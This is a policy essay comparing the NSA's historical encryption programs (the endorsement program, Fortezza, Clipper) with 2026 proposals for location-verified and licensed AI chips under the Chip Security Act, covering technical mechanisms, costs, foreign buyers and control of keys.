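The government was a much larger customer for Fortezza. In 1995, the NSA sought 750,000 cards for the Defense Department's new messaging system, which planners expected to have up to two million users by 2005. Netscape and Oracle announced that their software would support the card. As with the endorsement program, the Defense Department could provide a large market whether or not businesses bought the card too.

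The National Research Council's main recommendation in 1996 was that national policy should change to promote the widespread use of cryptography by individuals and businesses as well as by the government.

### Had the NSA learned from the first program?

Schneier thought that the endorsement program's failure outside government should have persuaded the NSA not to pursue Clipper. He has a point about the market. In 1994, the NSA still expected government use to "bring with it a commercial market, particularly in the defense sector," although its modules had never reached much beyond the government and its contractors. When senators asked how a chip with so few permitted makers would keep up with technology, the agency cited the STU-III as a success. It seems to have drawn its lesson from a telephone that sold well to the government and defense contractors, but Clipper needed to win over other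 customers.

NIST said the standard would remain worthwhile no matter how few private buyers it found, because it protected federal information without obstructing wiretaps. But the law-enforcement argument was about criminals using the telephone network, and a chip that only government offices bought would do nothing about them.

Still, the government responded to some of the old complaints. It let outside experts examine the cipher, although they had little time and relied heavily on the NSA's account of its own testing. It left DES alone and let users make their own session keys. The White House announced in *Questions and Answers About the Clinton Administration's Encryption Policy* (1994) that companies could export escrowed products. The chip was also cheap, at $26 once programmed.

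In 1995, the government proposed easier export licenses for software with keys of up to 64 bits, provided that an approved agent held the keys. The draft rules required an unclassified cipher, so the government was now willing to give up both the secret cipher and the sealed chip, two features that had limited the modules' appeal in the 1980s, as long as it kept its access to the keys. It also relied on a different incentive, since companies that wanted to sell stronger encryption abroad would have a reason to include escrow whether or not their American customers wanted it.

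That incentive disappeared when the government relaxed its export controls. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that new rules came out on 14 January 2000 and that the computer industry saw them as a victory. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) notes that privacy groups were still worried about government surveillance. By then the NSA had come to support looser controls. Landau attributes this change to new communications technology, changes in the telecommunications industry and the Defense Department's different role after the Cold War.

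The government had already made Skipjack public, on 24 June 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues posted their first analysis, *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998), the next day. By then William Crowell, a former deputy director of the NSA, had joined a commercial encryption company. He predicted in FCW's *Former NSA exec Crowell joins Cylink battles on for public private encryption* that the government would probably turn to commercial products too, choosing those with the best price for performance and the least risk.

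## Proposals for controlled AI chips, compared with the program part by part

In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require American companies to have a way to check whether AI chips they sell abroad have ended up in China or another restricted country. Export controls already limit sales to these countries, but smugglers get around them. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

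### What Congress and others have proposed

The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, endorsed the act and two related bills that day. He had not previously signaled support for them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his endorsement was the last approval the bills needed to join the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Negotiators had not yet released the final text.

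The act has become looser since senators introduced it in May 2025. The first version, in the U.S. Congress bill text, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the defense bill in June allows a year and requires only a "chip security mechanism," which need not be part of the chip. Commerce could accept any of the following:

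- periodic audits at the place where the buyer keeps the chips
- periodic statements from an American-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all of them
- a location check in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server
- another method that Commerce finds convincing

The June text covers only chips for data centers and exempts chips inside the United States. It also states that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a location check that needs new hardware, or a mechanism that stops a chip working outside a permitted area. These clauses limit what the act orders but not Commerce's other export powers. Two years after the act became law, Commerce would have to consider stronger mechanisms and could then require them.

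Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, told the hearing that any exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to." The June text does not guarantee that, since an audit would satisfy its requirements. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that a "periodic" audit could be predictable, giving a smuggler time to move the evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but the gap is clear from the text's wording.

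The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls Nvidia's representatives responding, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it.

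Nvidia has since partly confirmed this point in practice. On 30 November, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It already covered more than 100,000 data-center chips at the time.

Researchers have proposed more ambitious controls. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, a Washington think tank, 2024) suggests building secure mechanisms into chips so that the government could change export rules through a software update. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding mechanisms to AI processors to support international agreements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 possible mechanisms into monitoring,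 verification and enforcement, and notes that policy proposals have cited such mechanisms with little engineering analysis.

### How the controls would work

The main proposals rely on location verification, remote attestation and renewable licenses, all of which can use digital signatures. The signer computes a signature from a message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and whether it has changed.

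**Location verification.** A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes t seconds puts the chip at most ct/2 away, where c is about 300,000 km per second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 km away, which rules out mainland China.

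A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. However, someone who copied the private key out of the chip could answer from any computer near the server, so the check depends on tamper resistance, as the NSA's modules did. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be congested. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence combines communication delays with operating data from the servers.

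**Remote attestation.** This is a chip's signed report of its own state. The person checking the chip sends a random number N, and the chip returns

report = Sign(k, [N, H(firmware), serial number])

where k is the chip's private key and H(firmware) is a short fingerprint of its built-in control software. The checker compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. Including N stops the chip's owner from sending an old report again. Google already uses a similar method to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, as CNAS (2024) noted in a second report that December.

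**Renewable licenses.** An issuer signs a license that names a chip and sets an expiry date or a limit on computing. The chip checks the signature and runs normally if the license is valid. Otherwise it slows down or stops. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design with thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each checking for a current license. The same researchers had earlier proposed a firmware version, which would be quicker to deploy but could fail if an attacker physically defeated a single component.

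None of these checks requires reading the customer's data, so the privacy objections to Clipper apply less directly. But the licenses could let someone else switch off a customer's computers.

### What happens to a company that refuses

For private companies, the endorsement program was a voluntary certification. A bank that declined the modules lost only the NSA's assurance. For government contractors, the program was closer to a purchasing condition, because the government could insist that they use approved equipment.

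*Secure, Governable Chips* proposes using government money in a similar way. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which collaborated on the report, lists among its recommendations that the Commerce Department use advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it to a given specification. These commitments would fund the development of secure chips without relying on private demand, which the NSA overestimated.

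The Chip Security Act instead imposes a condition on exports. A company that refused to comply could still sell its chips in the United States but not abroad. Nvidia's new rule for neoclouds is similar, except that a private company sets it as a term of business.

The proposal closest to the NSA's endorsement is in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. It would lower the number of chips that buyers in less trusted countries could get under an exception for small orders. They could still buy up to the original limit of 1,700 if the chips had a "High Security" certification from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security and partner agencies. As in the NSA program, the government would certify privately made hardware against its own security goals, but the certificate would be worth money to the seller.

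A legal mandate would cover use as well as sale. Foster plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a license to operate advanced AI chips and a check before a chip could connect. If the bill applied inside the United States, it would go well beyond anything the NSA obtained for its modules or for Clipper.

### The available substitutes

In 1986, a bank that disliked the NSA's modules could keep buying DES chips or run DES on a computer it already owned. A company that wants to train a large AI model has no equally cheap alternative, because it needs thousands of fast processors, and office computers can't replace them whatever software they run.

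Few companies can make those processors, and their market is more concentrated than the market for DES chips was. Taiwan's TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The June text puts the obligations on chip designers and exporters and exempts firms that only manufacture, so Commerce would mainly have to supervise a few large companies.

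The government's legal power is probably a bigger difference than the number of firms. Export law lets the government forbid a sale, whereas the NSA could only stop endorsing DES products. Having few firms makes such a law easier to enforce, but it also gives the government a powerful opponent. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million on lobbying against an earlier chip bill. Faisal writes that Nvidia had helped get that bill removed from the previous year's defense package.

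Buyers can still smuggle chips or rent time on chips in another country. A location check would not detect renting, since a chip in Malaysia would correctly report its location while a customer in China used it. Congress is addressing this with separate language on remote access, and Nvidia says it is applying Commerce's new remote-access rules worldwide.

Rival chips are the closest modern equivalent of DES. CSIS reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC, so concentrated manufacturing has not kept it from getting advanced chips. Under the June text, a good enough substitute could in effect end the mandate. Commerce would assess rival chips every year and could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security interests, and if other export powers had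 not solved the problem.

### Who pays and who benefits

The NSA asked businesses to pay for protection against foreign spies, which most of them considered a low priority, but its modules at least gave them encryption. A location check on an AI chip gives a cloud company abroad much less, because its main purpose is to help the American government enforce export rules. Selling these chips therefore poses much the same problem as selling the NSA's modules did in the 1980s, with less to attract buyers.

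Supporters can offer buyers benefits in return for accepting the controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that location reports could make compliance easier by letting honest owners prove they had not diverted their chips. Other mechanisms could help protect AI models from theft. Under the June text, Commerce must recommend any changes that would allow more flexible exports of chips with security mechanisms. That flexibility could be valuable to buyers who would otherwise wait for a license or get no chips at all.

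The direct cost may also be low. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia gives Fleet Intelligence away. New security hardware would cost more to design, and if nothing pushed other customers to buy it, it might sell mainly to government buyers, as the endorsement program's products did. CSIS's *Trusted Chips* describes one existing trusted-chip program as tailored to defense and national security uses, where cost matters less.

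Built-in controls can succeed with ordinary customers, however. CNAS's second report cites the iPhone, whose hardware helps block unauthorized apps. People buy the phone for other reasons and accept the control. The NSA hoped its modules would spread inside attractive products in much the same way, but customers could buy similar products with DES.

A security flaw could do much more harm. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that attackers could exploit the mechanism to find sensitive computers or even disable them. American users would be at risk too, since companies sell the same chips in the United States. This is a strong objection to remote shutdown, which the original Senate bill required officials to study. It is a weaker objection to a location check that cannot stop the chip, and it does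 not apply to an audit by visiting inspectors.

### Open designs and control of the keys

Controlled AI chips need secret keys but, unlike Clipper's escrow, they don't need a secret algorithm. Designers could publish the whole procedure for a location check and let outsiders look for flaws before anyone relied on it.

Publishing the procedure would answer the complaint that nobody could test the NSA's ciphers. But chip designers keep their circuits as trade secrets, so buyers would still have to trust that the processor matched the published design and contained nothing more. The June text requires Commerce to consult the public but allows it to put part of its reports to Congress in a classified annex.

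Supporters also argue that the checks can respect privacy. IAPS presents on-chip governance as a way to reduce national security risks "while protecting user privacy." A location check can support this claim, because the server needs only the chip's identity and how far away it could be. But the June text would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip sold abroad. Even if each check collects little data, the government could combine these records into a detailed map of other countries' computing power.

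The bankers objected most strongly to NSA control of their keys. How far that objection applies to AI chips depends on what the key is used for. Someone who stole a chip's signing key could lie about the chip's location, while whoever controlled the licensing key could decide whether the chip worked at all. A foreign hospital or bank using licensed chips would depend on the issuer for each renewal, even if the issuer could read none of its data.

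*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* raises the possibility of requiring several parties to approve a chip's use. If a license needed signatures from any three of five organizations, no two of them could issue or block one on their own. Clipper also divided its keys, but both holders were American agencies. A similar arrangement would do little to reassure a foreign buyer, who would probably want some signatures to come from outside the United States.

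The June text does not specify who would run the location servers or hold the keys. Companies considering the NSA's Type 2 modules faced similar uncertainty, but exporters would be less free to wait for an answer, because Commerce could make compliance a condition of sale.

### Foreign buyers

The NSA program and the Chip Security Act treat foreigners in nearly opposite ways. The NSA intended Type 2 modules for American customers and at first barred foreigners from using them, whereas the Act would apply only to chips abroad. The modules were also optional for a New York bank in 1986, while a cloud company in Singapore would have to accept any required check to buy American chips legally.

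For that buyer, the 1995 offer of easier export for escrowed software is a better precedent than the endorsement program. The offer lost its value once the government relaxed its export rules. Certified AI chips would likewise appeal only while uncertified ones remained hard to export and foreign chips remained worse or scarcer.

China is a less important customer for controlled chips than it might seem. One of the bills Scott endorsed would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and others in their class for at least 18 months. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, Faisal reports, although it still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the latest quarter. The controls would mainly affect buyers in other countries, whose cooperation the United States needs.

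Foreign buyers may resent on-chip controls. CNAS warned in its first report that export controls risked alienating partner nations and encouraging companies to remove American parts from their supply chains, and it offered on-chip controls as a more precise alternative. A country might accept a location check if doing so got it more chips. A license that Washington could refuse to renew would be much harder to accept, and could give the country a reason to pay more for a rival chip.

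Distrust matters even more for the international agreements that Petrie and colleagues have in mind. A government that suspects the United States of spying would have to rely on processors designed by American companies. Published designs and shared keys would help, but that government would also need a way to inspect the chips.

### Whether the certifier gathers intelligence

The NSA ran the program in the 1980s, and its intelligence mission gave customers a reason to doubt its designs. The June text instead puts Commerce in charge, and *Secure, Governable Chips* recommends an interagency group led by NIST, so on paper both clearly depart from the earlier arrangement.

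Putting Commerce in charge may reassure American companies more than foreign ones. Commerce would have to consult the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the June text does not itself bar sharing the record of chip locations with intelligence agencies. Civilian control of the keys did not satisfy critics of the Clipper chip either.

Nvidia's plans could add to the suspicion. When it announced its rule for neoclouds, it also described a new team for global intelligence and national security. The team's members have worked in government and will work with the intelligence community. This could help Nvidia find smugglers, but it also gives foreign customers a reason to ask who else will see the data from Fleet Intelligence.
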